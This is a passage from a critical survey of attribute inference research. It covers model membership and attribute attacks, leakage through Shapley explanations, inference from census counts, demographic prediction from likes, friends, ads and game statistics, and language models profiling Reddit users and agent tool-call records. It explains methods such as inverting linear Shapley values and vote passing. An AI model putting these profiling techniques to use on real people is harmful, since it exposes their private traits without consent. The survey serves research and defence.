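Yeom's attack infers an attribute through a series of membership tests. Such tests often work, but *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) explains why success at membership inference does not carry over to attribute inference. A membership test usually has to distinguish a training record from another person's record, which may be very different. To infer whether a person named Carla is married, the test has to distinguish her real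 record from a copy in which only the marital status differs. A model tends to give almost the same output for both.

They measured an attack's advantage as

Pr[correct guess | record in training data] − Pr[correct guess | record not in training data]

Imputation has no advantage on this measure, because it works equally well on both groups. Zhao and colleagues proved that any attribute attack with a real advantage could be turned into a test that separates training records from near copies. The tester hides one attribute of a record, runs the attack to recover it, and classifies the record as a training record if the attack succeeds. So if no such test works, no attribute attack can have much advantage. The proof assumes that the near copy is about as plausible as the original, which is reasonable for a shopping record with one item changed but may not be for a sparse record of places visited.

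Their experiments agreed with the theory. On check-ins from the social network Foursquare, five membership tests did little better than chance against outsiders who closely resembled someone in the training data, and improved as the resemblance weakened. Three attribute attacks had a negligible advantage, even on models that were heavily *overfitted*, meaning they had memorised their training data at the expense of general patterns. Yeom and colleagues had found that overfitting helped their attack, but their models predicted a number, whereas those of Zhao and colleagues predicted a category.

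The attacks did better when Zhao and colleagues accepted approximate guesses, counting a guess as correct if it was no further from the truth than a typical random guess. By this standard the attacks had an advantage, which grew with overfitting. A model that has memorised a 67-year-old patient's record may respond almost identically if the age is changed to 66, but quite differently if it is changed to 30. Approximate inference is a risk for attributes such as age and income, where a near miss is still informative, but it matters less for a single attribute such as religion, where a guess is usually either right or wrong.

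### Groups that are more exposed than average

The imputation comparison became a standard objection to claims of leakage, and Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) made two replies to it in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*. The first is that the comparison assumes too capable an adversary, because imputation needs a sample that resembles the training data and an outsider may not have one. They tested this on the Adult data set, about 45,000 records from the 1994 US census data, with marital status as the missing attribute. Imputation from a well-matched sample was right 74% of the time, compared with about 70% for two attacks on the model. But imputation did worse than both attacks, however large the sample was, when the marital status that made up 52% of the training data made up only 10% or 20% of the adversary's sample.

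Their second reply is that some people are at greater risk than the averages suggest. The attacks work best where the missing attribute correlates strongly with the model's output, a correlation that varies between groups. In the Adult data, the correlation between marital status and income ranged from −0.17 in one occupation to −0.55 in another.

An adversary can look for the exposed groups without knowing anyone's marital status. For each person in a group, the adversary queries the model once with "married" and once with "single", and plots the two confidence scores as a single point. The adversary then fits one line through the points for high earners and another through those for low earners. A wide angle between the lines means that marital status strongly affects the model's confidence for that group, so its answers reveal more about who is married.

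The table shows one attack's accuracy on the Adult data, first for everyone and then for the tenth of people the adversary judged most exposed. The adversary selected this tenth separately for each imputation method.

| Method | Everyone | Top tenth, by occupation | Top tenth, by four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the model | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| Imputation, well-matched sample | 74% | 82% | 78% |
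| Imputation, poorly matched sample | 65% | 65% | 69% |

The 87% result is the most impressive because it beats even an adversary with ideal data. Kabir and colleagues treat such results as evidence that the model leaks private information. They are right if leakage includes population patterns the adversary did not already know, but beating imputation does not show that the model leaked individual records.

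For some of their other results, Kabir and colleagues selected census and hospital records so that the correlation differed between groups by set amounts. The attack reached 100% accuracy on the most exposed 1% of these hospital records, but this is little evidence of what an adversary would find in a real hospital. The method also ranked the hospital groups in nearly the reverse order of their true exposure. Kabir and colleagues count this as a success because a reversed ranking is still informative, but a real adversary would have to know to reverse it.

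Their proposed defence, *balanced correlation*, removes the differences between groups before training. Suppose marital status and income have a correlation of 0.4 among men and 0.1 among women. The defender leaves out some of the men's records, chosen so that the correlation among the remaining men is also 0.1, and trains the model on what is left. This cut the gap in attack accuracy between men and women from 12.5 percentage points to 2.1 in the census data, and from 12.1 to 0.9 in the hospital data. The models were about as accurate as before, although the defence had discarded a third of the training records. Across 51 groups, one for each state and the District of Columbia, the gap shrank from 22.9 points to 10.9, and accuracy against the most exposed group fell from 74% to 63%.

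Kabir and colleagues tested the defence only on the two data sets in which they had created the differences. The defence also requires the defender to choose which groups to balance, and balancing by sex may not protect people in an exposed occupation. It cannot stop an adversary who learns the same patterns from another source.

### Leakage through explanations

Some services also explain their decisions, for example by showing how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered a credit score. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit such explanations. Only four cover attacks that aim to recover private information about a person's record. The rest cover attacks that aim to copy the model or infer whether a record was in its training data.

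Duddu and Boutet inferred race and sex from models' explanations of their predictions. On four data sets, the explanations revealed more about these attributes than the predictions did. This happened even when the model had never received the sensitive attributes, because the weight it gave to proxies for them differed between groups.

The arithmetic is simplest for a linear model, which adds up a weighted score. A common type of explanation, the Shapley value, divides a prediction among the inputs. In a linear model with unrelated inputs, each one's share is

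share = weight × (person's value − average value)

Suppose a model adds 2 points per year of age and the average age is 40. If a customer's report attributes 50 points to age, the customer is 25 years older than average, or 65. Toma and Kikuchi showed that exact Shapley values from a linear regression reveal the inputs without error. For more complicated models, Luo and colleagues had the adversary submit invented records, learn how explanations relate to inputs, and use this to infer the inputs behind someone else's report. They demonstrated the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

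The victim is the customer whose report the adversary has obtained, and that customer may never have been in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues point out that differentially private training therefore does not protect them. The more direct remedy is to treat the reports as sensitive data and limit who can see them and how long the company keeps them. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that many studies add explanations and change the attack method at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much the explanations contributed. The proper baseline is the same adversary without the explanations.

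### Testing published statistics with randomised answers

A more direct way to rule out imputation is to make the sensitive attribute random. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye did this in *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics* (2026) when testing DeSIA, an attack on published counts. They took individual records from a privacy-protected file released by the US Census Bureau, treated them as the confidential data, and replaced each person's answer to whether they were Hispanic with the result of a coin toss. Age, sex and race then could not help predict the answer, so an adversary could exceed 50% accuracy only if the published counts leaked it.

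DeSIA first checks whether the counts allow only one answer. Suppose they show that a block has 40 Asian residents, seven of them Hispanic, and 39 Asian adults, seven of them Hispanic. The one Asian child can't be Hispanic, because that would make eight. For much larger sets of counts, the attack uses a program to search for a population consistent with all of them. The program finds one possible answer for the target, then excludes that answer and searches again. If no other population fits the counts, the first answer must be right.

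If both answers remain possible, DeSIA estimates which is more likely. It simulates 20,000 populations that include the target. In each, it gives everyone a random answer and calculates the resulting counts. A classifier then learns which counts tend to go with each of the target's possible answers.

Mao and colleagues tested DeSIA on groups of roughly 450 people, with only one published count for every four people. It achieved an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier attack. When the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 people without the attribute, it correctly flagged 14% of those with it. The attack normally uses a sample of similar people's records, but it did almost as well (an AUC of 0.72) with artificial records generated from the published counts alone. Adding random noise to the counts gradually weakened the attack.

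Because the answers were random, this is much clearer evidence of leakage from people's own records than a comparison with imputation. It still assumes an adversary who knows the target's block, age, sex and race, and that nobody else in the data shares them. The coin tosses also make the measured risk a lower limit, because a real adversary could combine the counts with population patterns. In a separate test that kept the real correlations, Mao and colleagues found that imputation could be almost perfectly accurate without any published counts.

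## Predicting demographics from likes, friends, ratings and ads

Most guesses about strangers need only behavioural records from other people who have disclosed the attribute, from which a predictor can learn population patterns. Unlike attacks on trained models, these guesses don't require the ability to query or inspect an existing model. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, borrow the term *behavioural residue* from personality research for the traces that make these guesses possible, such as browsing histories, which people leave without meaning to describe themselves.

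### Compressing a table of Facebook likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles through an app called myPersonality. The data included their Likes, the pages they had endorsed, which ranged from brands and bands to jokes. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages, with a 1 where the person had liked the page and a 0 elsewhere. Only about 0.3% of the cells contained a 1.

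A regression with a separate weight for each page would have almost as many weights as people to learn from, so it would fit many patterns that were only coincidences. Kosinski and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition (SVD), which replaces the table's thousands of columns, one for each page, with a few *components*. Each component is a weighted sum of a person's Likes, with the weights chosen so that the components together reproduce the original table as closely as possible.

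Suppose that people who like a gardening page often like a birdwatching page too, and that fans of a skateboarding page often like one about video games. One component might give the first two pages a weight of 0.5 each and the other two −0.5 each. Someone who likes both of the first two scores 1, and someone who likes both of the others scores −1. A regression on people of known age might then find that

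age = 35 + 15 × component

which puts the first person at 50 and the second at 20. Someone who likes only the birdwatching page scores 0.5, for an estimated age of 42.5. Pages that attract the same people end up in the same component, which reduces the risk of counting redundant clues twice. SVD also makes no use of anyone's age, so people who never state theirs still help the adversary to find the components.

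The real study kept 100 components for most attributes and 30 for a few with less data. It used linear regression for numerical attributes and logistic regression for those with two values. To test the predictions, the researchers split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the regression on nine, predicted the attributes of the tenth, and repeated this for each group. The true values came from profiles, surveys and, for ethnicity, the researchers' reading of profile photos.

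| Attribute | AUC | Share of the commoner value |
|---|---|---|
| African American or White | 0.95 | 84% |
| Gender | 0.93 | 62% |
| Gay or straight, men | 0.88 | 96% |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 65% |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 90% |
| Gay or straight, women | 0.75 | 98% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs, cigarettes | 0.65–0.73 | 50–79% |
| Parents together until the person was 21 | 0.60 | 56% |

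These scores are easy to mistake for accuracy, partly because the paper's abstract says the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men "in 88% of cases". The 88% is how often the model scores a random gay man higher than a random straight one, but a real adversary does not get pairs known to contain one of each. Only 4.3% of the men in the study counted as gay, so calling every man straight would be 96% accurate.

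If gay and straight men's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a cut-off that flags 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men. Among 1,000 men in the study's proportions, it would flag 34 gay men and 191 straight men, so only 15% of those flagged would be gay. A stricter cut-off that flagged 1% of straight men would find about a quarter of the gay men, and about half of those flagged would be gay, with the rest flagged by mistake. That share is far higher than the 4.3% of men in the study who were gay, and high enough to endanger someone in a hostile country.

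Few of the useful Likes were obviously related to the trait they predicted. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on weaker clues from popular pages, such as those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Avoiding revealing pages is therefore a poor defence, since nobody can tell in advance which pages are revealing. A single random Like was enough to predict better than chance, and each further Like improved accuracy by less.

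For numerical attributes, Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations between predicted and true values of 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For the personality trait of openness, the correlation was 0.43, not far below the 0.50 between scores from two sittings of the same questionnaire.

Income was harder to predict. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) applied much the same method to 2,623 Americans who had stated their income in a survey. Predictions from Likes alone had a correlation of 0.27 with stated income, slightly below the 0.30 for predictions from education. Adding the text of status updates raised the correlation to 0.43, about the same as the 0.42 from conventional facts including age, education, industry and zip code. For an adversary who already had those facts, the Likes did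 not improve the prediction.

### Friends and groups

Another approach relies on *homophily*, the tendency of people to resemble those they associate with. It works even on people who keep their profiles private, because others may reveal their connections. Zheleva and Getoor (2009), in *To Join or Not to Join*, pointed out that Facebook users who hid their friend lists still appeared on their friends' public lists, and that public groups displayed all their members.

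The researchers collected profiles with known attributes, treated a random half as private, and tried to infer the hidden attributes. Their data included 9,179 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr, from 55 countries, and the first-year students at a small college who used Facebook. The Facebook data did not include groups, so they used favourite books, music and films instead.

| Method | Country, Flickr | Gender, Facebook | Politics, Facebook |
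|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest value | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Majority of friends | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Each friend as a separate clue | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Each group as a separate clue | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |
| Friends and groups together | 64.8% | 72.5% | 57.8% |

Predicting a user's country from the majority of their friends hardly helped, because fewer than a quarter of Flickr friendships connected people from the same country. A classifier that treated every possible friend as a separate feature did much better. It can learn, for example, that a certain user's friends are mostly Brazilian, even if that user lives in Spain.

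Groups were even more informative, especially after Zheleva and Getoor discarded those with mixed membership. They measured the mix in bits of uncertainty, with zero meaning that a group's known members all came from one country. Using only groups that scored below half a bit, they could predict the country of about half of the private Flickr users, and 84% of these predictions were right. One such group was called "::PONX::", which turned out to be the title of a Mexican magazine. Membership in it suggested that a user who claimed to be from all over the world probably lived in Mexico. The attack failed when private users stayed out of such uniform groups.

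Zheleva and Getoor failed to predict political views, and predictions from group membership were less accurate than always guessing the most common label. This need not contradict the AUC of 0.85 that Kosinski and colleagues achieved from Likes, because they had nearly 10,000 people and only two political labels, while Zheleva and Getoor had 965 students, six labels and about 25 favourites per student.

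Adding friends to groups made no significant difference in these tests. Gong and Liu (2018), in *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Social Networks*, an extension of a paper they published in 2016, found that combining friends with behaviour helps considerably if the adversary does it differently. They used 1.1 million profiles from Google+, a social network that Google has since closed, together with the same people's public reviews of apps, books and films. The aim was to infer what someone had studied, where they had worked and which cities they had lived in. Their method passes votes around the network:

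1. The target starts with all the votes.
2. In each round, every user gives 10% of their votes back to the target and passes on the rest. A third of these go to friends, a third to people who reviewed the same items and a third to people with a known attribute in common.
3. After about 20 rounds the totals settle, and people closely connected to the target hold more votes than they otherwise would.
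4. Each user divides their votes equally among their own attribute values, and the value with the most votes is the guess.

If one user with 30 votes has lived in Paris and Rome, each city gets 15. If another with 20 votes has lived only in Rome, Rome wins by 35 to 15. In symbols, each round of passing is

s(new) = αe + (1 − α)Mᵀs(old)

where s lists everyone's votes, e places all the votes on the target, M holds the share that each user passes to every other user, and α is the 10% that returns. Gong and Liu proved that if α were zero, the votes would end up distributed in the same way for every target, so everyone would get the same guess.

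Averaged over the three attributes, this method's first guess was right 7 percentage points more often than the best method based on friends alone, and 22 points more often than the best one based on reviews alone. Combining friends and reviews into one list of clues for a logistic regression did about 10 points worse than using friends alone. Zheleva and Getoor had joined their lists in a similar way, which may be why they saw no benefit. Some of the 10-point gap is probably due to the weakness of logistic regression on such sparse data, since it also did worse than vote-passing when both used only reviews. The star ratings added little, and mattered less than which items people had reviewed.

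The method picked the correct city from 70 candidates for 57% of targets. Accuracy rose to 92% when the adversary attacked only the half of targets with the clearest results. But every target had reviewed at least five items, which was true of only about one in 20 Google+ users. The defence AttriGuard, discussed later, alters such records before users share them.

### Working backwards from ads

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, predicted people's demographics from the ads Facebook showed them, which users don't choose as they do likes, friendships and reviews. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target sensitive categories such as religion and political belief, but its ad delivery software still favours people likely to respond to each ad, so different groups continue to see different ads. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone could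 secretly collect these ads through an ordinary browser extension, such as a coupon finder, because such extensions often have permission to read the pages a user visits.

Chen and colleagues used data from 891 Australians who had installed a research plug-in and filled in a questionnaire. The plug-in recorded about 435,000 ads between 2021 and 2023. The earlier researchers had trained predictors on labelled examples, but Chen and colleagues relied on the general knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google language model that newer ones have since overtaken. They used it to describe each ad in words, then to guess the user's attributes, with reasons, from the ads in each browsing session. They then had it combine the reasons from all the sessions into one profile.

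The main baseline was the most common value in the Australian census or, for party preference, in an election survey. The table also includes a tougher baseline, the most common value among the volunteers, derived from the study's breakdown of participants.

| Attribute | Commonest in population | Commonest among volunteers | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36.5% | 63.5% | 74.9% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 20.8% | 20.8% | 41.2% |
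| Education (3 levels) | 21.8% | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Employment (3 types) | 56.7% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Party (5 options) | 3.1% | 37.1% | 39.9% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.3% | 16.5% | 9.1% |

The population baselines are weak because the volunteers were so unlike other Australians. Only 3% of them supported the Liberal–National coalition, so a baseline that always guessed the coalition was almost always wrong. Always guessing Labor would have been right nearly as often as the language model. The results for age and gender are much more convincing. The model's age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average, compared with two for the census baseline. But its income guesses were off by 2.7 brackets, compared with 3.1, and it picked the exact bracket less often than either baseline.

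Chen and colleagues also report *macro F1*, which averages the F1 scores of all groups equally, so that a predictor cannot score well by ignoring small groups. Calling everyone a full-time worker is right 57% of the time and gives an F1 of 72% for full-time workers, but zero for part-time workers and the unemployed. Its macro F1 is therefore 24%, compared with 35% for the language model.

For education, the language model had a macro F1 of 34%, compared with 24% for random guesses in census proportions and 12% for always guessing the most common level in the census. Always guessing the most common level among the volunteers would have scored about 20%. The ads therefore helped the model distinguish levels of education, even though they barely increased the number of correct guesses.

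The claim that a single browsing session is enough has less support. The model predicted gender with 59% accuracy from one session, which typically had about seven ads, compared with 75% from the full history. Newer models did better in a test on 100 sessions. GPT-5 reached 76% and six human judges averaged 74%, but the judges saw the images while the models worked from written descriptions. The difference in cost was much clearer, at about 18 cents to process 100 sessions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $40 for a person's time.

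Inferring someone's attributes from their ads differs somewhat from guessing from population patterns. The language model supplies the general knowledge, but the ads depend on what Facebook has recorded about that particular user, so they reveal some of that information to anyone who can see the page. The ads in this study were passive, unlike the interactive ones in a simulation discussed later.

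### Clues from a video game

In a University of Cambridge press release, Kosinski said he believed the results from Likes would apply to a wider range of online behaviour. Other researchers have since tried unlikely sources. In *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Multiplayer Video Games*, Tricomi, Facciolo and colleagues (2023) studied Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Tracking websites publish detailed statistics on players, who use them to improve. These statistics, such as kills and match lengths, seem to have even less to do with private life than ratings on a video platform, which earlier work had used to predict gender with an AUC of 0.84.

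Tricomi and colleagues surveyed 484 players and linked their answers to 26,241 matches. Some correlations made sense in hindsight. Kills were related to age, perhaps because younger players are more aggressive, and players' gender was related to the gender of the characters they chose. By averaging predictions over up to 30 matches, the researchers predicted whether a player had a job with 75% accuracy and their age bracket with 67%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been about 57% and 54% accurate. Personality was harder to predict, and for openness and agreeableness the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

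The most alarming result was a precision of up to 97% in identifying players aged 13 to 18. The predictor found about half of them, enough for someone looking for children to harass. But that was only about five teenagers in a test group of 81, and if the true precision were 70%, five correct identifications in a row would still happen about one time in six. Tricomi and colleagues repeated the test on five different splits, but all of them came from the same small pool of players. Their 90% precision in finding "purchasers", meaning anyone who had ever bought items in the game, is barely better than the 89% they would have got by labelling every player a purchaser.

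### Whether the patterns carry over

All these researchers tested their predictions on people who had disclosed the attribute, because they needed the answer to check the predictions. In the friendship studies, the "private" users had made the attribute public, and the researchers hid it for the test. Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from a profile field that said whether a user was interested in men or women. A gay man who wanted to keep his orientation secret would have left the field blank and been excluded, or given a false answer and been counted as straight. In the ad study, 108 of the 891 volunteers declined to state their income. Chen and colleagues had to exclude them from the income test, although they were the people most like an adversary's real targets.

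The samples were also unusual in age, education and gender. The average age of the myPersonality volunteers was 26, about three quarters of the ad study's volunteers had a degree, and 95% of the Dota 2 players were male. If an attribute is rarer in another population, a predictor can rank people there just as well and still make many more false identifications.

Behaviour also changes. The volunteers in the 2013 study had an average of 170 Likes each, while those Matz and colleagues recruited in 2015 had 822. Tricomi and colleagues suggest that old data may still be useful for attacking Dota 2 players, because large surveys in 2016 and 2021 gave similar results. Those results show that the same sorts of people were playing, but the way they played may have changed.

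In *Taipan*, Song and Palanisamy (2026) tested how well predictions carry over from one social network to another. Their attack uses a graph neural network, which describes each person with a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes in their friends' numbers. After two rounds, the list also reflects friends of friends. The attack learns from a network in which several sensitive attributes are known. It then adapts to a second network, where they are hidden, by also training on its most confident guesses there as if they were true.

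Song and Palanisamy tested the attack on users from two regions of Pokec, a Slovak social network. When it was trained on people from the same region as its targets, the average AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77 in the first region and between 0.77 and 0.80 in the second, depending on the type of neural network. When it was trained on the first region and tested on the second, the average fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. Training a separate predictor for each attribute transferred better, at 0.67 to 0.73, but that was also about 0.1 lower than its results within the second region. In the hardest test, they trained the attack on one set of credit records, linked into a network, and applied it to another from a different source. The average AUC was between 0.51 and 0.54, scarcely better than chance, although they describe the attack as still effective there.

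## Language models tested on written posts and records of agent activity

A classifier that guesses age from likes or friendships needs labelled examples and works only on the kind of data it was designed for. Large language models avoid both restrictions because they accept ordinary writing and have already learned a good deal in training about how people of different ages, places and occupations live and talk. An adversary can give one model a stranger's posts and ask about any attribute. Chen and colleagues relied on this general knowledge to guess demographics from Facebook ads, but other researchers had tried it on written posts first.

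### Reading Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine language models on 520 public Reddit profiles. The useful clues were often details a writer would hardly notice. In one illustrative comment, the writer complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guessed that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

To establish the right answers, the researchers read all 5,814 comments and recorded whichever of eight attributes they could infer, and how certain they were. They could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while the models got only the comments and their dates. GPT-4, the most accurate of the nine models, matched 85.5% of the 1,066 answers about which the researchers were at least "quite certain", and 95.2% when allowed three guesses per attribute. The accuracy of its first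 guesses ranged from 62.5% for income, which was divided into five bands, to 97.8% for sex. A guess at someone's exact age counted as right if it was within five years.

The 85.5% score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers, because the answers came from them and not from the Reddit users. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, but the test included only the quarter that the researchers were confident about. The researchers had also picked forums likely to contain personal details, such as those for particular cities. GPT-4 could evidently pick up clues nearly as well as a person with a search engine, but the score doesn't show that it can work out 85% of what Reddit users keep to themselves.

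The cost saving is clearer. Two researchers spent a combined 112 hours on labelling, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 finished in under half an hour for about $20, which makes it practical to profile a whole forum instead of a single target.

GPT-4's training data might have included these comments, so its answers could have been memorised. Staab and colleagues checked by giving models the first part of each of 720 long comments and asking for the rest. The models could reproduce little except things such as well-known jokes and web links. This suggests that they made their guesses by applying population patterns to the text they were given.

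Two smaller tests in the same paper use labels that don't depend on what a reader can guess. In the first, GPT-4 received partial profiles of 1,000 foreign-born New Yorkers from a census survey. Each listed a few facts, such as area, occupation and marital status, and GPT-4 had to guess a missing one. With no examples to learn from, it did better on all five attributes tested than always guessing the most common answer would have. It was almost as accurate as a classifier trained on about 100,000 similar records on place of birth, income and sex, but not on race or education. In the second test, GPT-4 read 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people, drawn from a collection with equal numbers of men and women, and identified their sex correctly 90% of the time. The best specialised classifier in a 2018 competition scored 82% on a different sample.

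### Inventing people to test on

Staab and colleagues did not publish the Reddit profiles they studied, because these contained personal data. They also ruled out using real people to test whether a chatbot could coax users into revealing personal details. Instead, they had GPT-4 play both the chatbot and 20 invented users. As the chatbot, GPT-4 guessed the users' location, age and sex correctly 59% of the time.

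*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into SynthPAI, a data set that anyone could use. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with eight attributes and a writing style. Language models then played these people in 103 simulated discussion threads and produced 7,823 comments. The models were told to let the profile show strongly in their comments without stating any attribute outright. A person then checked which attributes the comments revealed.

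To see whether the comments were realistic, the researchers showed 40 people a mixture of real and invented ones. The participants could tell which were which only 51.9% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy was also fairly similar on the two kinds of data:

| Attribute | Real Reddit users | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% |
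| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% |

Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute most of the drops to real people sometimes stating their age or city outright. Across 18 language models, the more capable ones did better on the invented people, as they had on the real ones, so SynthPAI is a reasonable way to compare models or defences.

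SynthPAI, a data set of comments by invented users, is a poor way to find out how much real people give away. Participants in the test of its realism judged comments one at a time, and half of the comments are under 70 characters long, so the test could not show whether a whole comment history resembles a person's. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the invented users also have fewer and much shorter posts than real ones. The data set keeps only the labels that a human checker could infer correctly, 1,110 of a possible 2,400.

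A deeper problem is that the clues themselves came from a language model. If two models both associate nurses with complaints about night shifts, one will write the complaint and the other will infer from it that the writer is a nurse, whether or not real nurses complain. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that language models significantly outperformed people at profiling invented social media users, but some of that advantage could come from models reading clues that other models had generated. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark with images, states that it does not estimate how common such exposure is on a platform.

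Real conversations are also messier than synthetic ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list lasting facts about users from both kinds of chat, and asked people to check them. The checkers judged an additional 22% of the facts problematic when the chats were real. Typical errors included concluding from a single translation request that a user was learning French, and crediting a user with five years in marketing because of a fictional cover letter. The checkers often disagreed, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but errors like these are easy to miss when every simulated user writes in character. Studies of volunteers' own chat histories, covered in the next section, are a better guide to accuracy.

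### Tracing a guess to particular posts

A language model can usually give reasons for its guess, but they may not be why it made that guess. *GraphProfiler*, by Khan, He and colleagues (2026), makes each guess easier to check. It extracts people, places, activities and the relationships between them from a user's posts into a network, and links each item to the post it came from. For each attribute, a language model then searches the network, makes a guess and cites the items it used.

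On SynthPAI, this method was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.7% for giving the model all the posts, as Staab and colleagues had done. Both figures are higher than GPT-4's earlier 76%, but Khan and colleagues used a newer model and a smaller set of labels, and counted a guess as correct if it named the right country when the true answer was a city.

They also tested it on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories in which users had displayed their age or sex beside their usernames. The researchers used these self-reported details as labels and removed comments that directly stated either attribute. *GraphProfiler* was right 84.6% of the time across 208 users. The simpler method was right 92.1% of the time, but it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model to read at once. This is stronger evidence about real people than the original Reddit experiment,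 at least for age and sex, though it again covers only people who chose to disclose them.

The guesses typically cited about 3% of a user's posts. To test whether those posts mattered, Khan and colleagues took 30 users from each data set whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. In PANDORA, 73% of the guesses were still right. Deleting the same number of random posts left 88% right, so the cited posts seem to matter, but their content explains only part of the 27-point drop. The rest may come from variation in the system's answers each time it rebuilds the network. A user who deleted the most revealing 3% of their posts would usually remain exposed, because long histories repeat the same clues.

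### Completing a profile from an agent's tool calls

AI agents create a different kind of record when they carry out tasks by calling outside services, or *tools*, such as a map or a flight search. Each service has access to the agent's requests and its own replies, but not necessarily to the user's conversation. Suppose an agent planning a trip asks a map service for step-free routes and a rail service for trains that avoid Friday lunchtime. Together, these requests hint at a disability and a religion without mentioning either.

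*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivacyTrace, a benchmark for measuring what records of agent activity reveal about a person. It contains 1,000 invented adults from 26 countries, each with 17 attributes. Thirteen are characteristics such as age, religion, income and health, and the other four are identifiers: name, email address, phone number and government ID.

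Language models left to invent people tend to produce too narrow a range. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) found that synthetic profiles clustered in a small set of nationalities. Duan and colleagues therefore started with about 96,500 candidate profiles and weighted them to match population statistics:

new weight = old weight × (target share ÷ current share)

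If Indonesians made up 2.4% of the candidates but 4.8% of the target population, the procedure would double every Indonesian candidate's weight. It then adjusts the weights in the same way for other targets, such as the mix of religions in each country. Each adjustment slightly shifts the results of earlier ones, so the procedure keeps cycling through all 25 sets of targets. The researchers drew the final 1,000 people using these weights.

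A language model then devised four tasks for each person, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. A simulated user who knew the person's profile discussed each task with an agent, which called real tools on 25 servers. This produced 4,000 records with 67,950 tool calls. The adversary, another language model, guessed all 17 attributes from each record. For comparison, it also guessed them given only their definitions.

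| What the adversary saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Definitions only | 17.97% |
| Tool names and order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, with what the tools returned | 24.54% |
| The same, with what the agent asked for | 27.71% |
| Complete record of one task | 26.25% |
| Complete records of all four tasks, linked | 32.77% |

Out of 17 attributes, the adversary got about 3 right with no evidence, 4.5 with evidence from one task and 5.5 with evidence from four tasks. The identifiers lower these averages because the adversary got only 35 of 16,000 right. Excluding identifiers, its success rate from a single task would be about 34%, compared with roughly 24% for guessing. It was right about citizenship 58% of the time and about religion 50% of the time.

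The agent's requests revealed more about the user than the results it got back, probably because a search returns many options unrelated to the user. When the adversary saw only tool names and their order, it did worse than with no evidence, presumably because it drew conclusions from meaningless details.

Duan and colleagues then split the attack into two stages, which tests the completion of a partial profile directly:

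1. The adversary reads the record, picks out the attributes it seems to support, and guesses those.
2. With the record taken away, the adversary sees only the first-stage guesses and fills in everything else.

The first stage picked about three attributes per record, and 46% of its guesses were right. The second stage therefore worked from partial profiles in which more than half the entries were wrong. It guessed 21.78% of the remaining attributes correctly, compared with 18.48% when the same attributes were guessed with no evidence. Overall, the two-stage attack was right 25.83% of the time, nearly as often as the attack that used the whole record throughout.

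The 3.3-point gain shows that a few inferred facts help an adversary infer others, but most of the correct guesses did not need them. The second stage got 12,237 attributes right, while guessing without evidence got 10,384 of the same set right. The partial profiles therefore added a net 1,853 correct guesses, or 15% of the second stage's total. For example, if the first stage finds that someone lives in Jakarta, the second can infer that they are probably an Indonesian citizen and a Muslim, which it would not have guessed about a random person. It may also predict that they have no mental health condition, which is likely to be right only because most people have none.

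Completion nevertheless accounts for about a third of the two-stage attack's advantage over guessing without evidence. The rest came from attributes that were more directly evident in the tool calls. This comparison may overstate the advantage, since always naming the most common value in the population might beat a language model's blind guesses.

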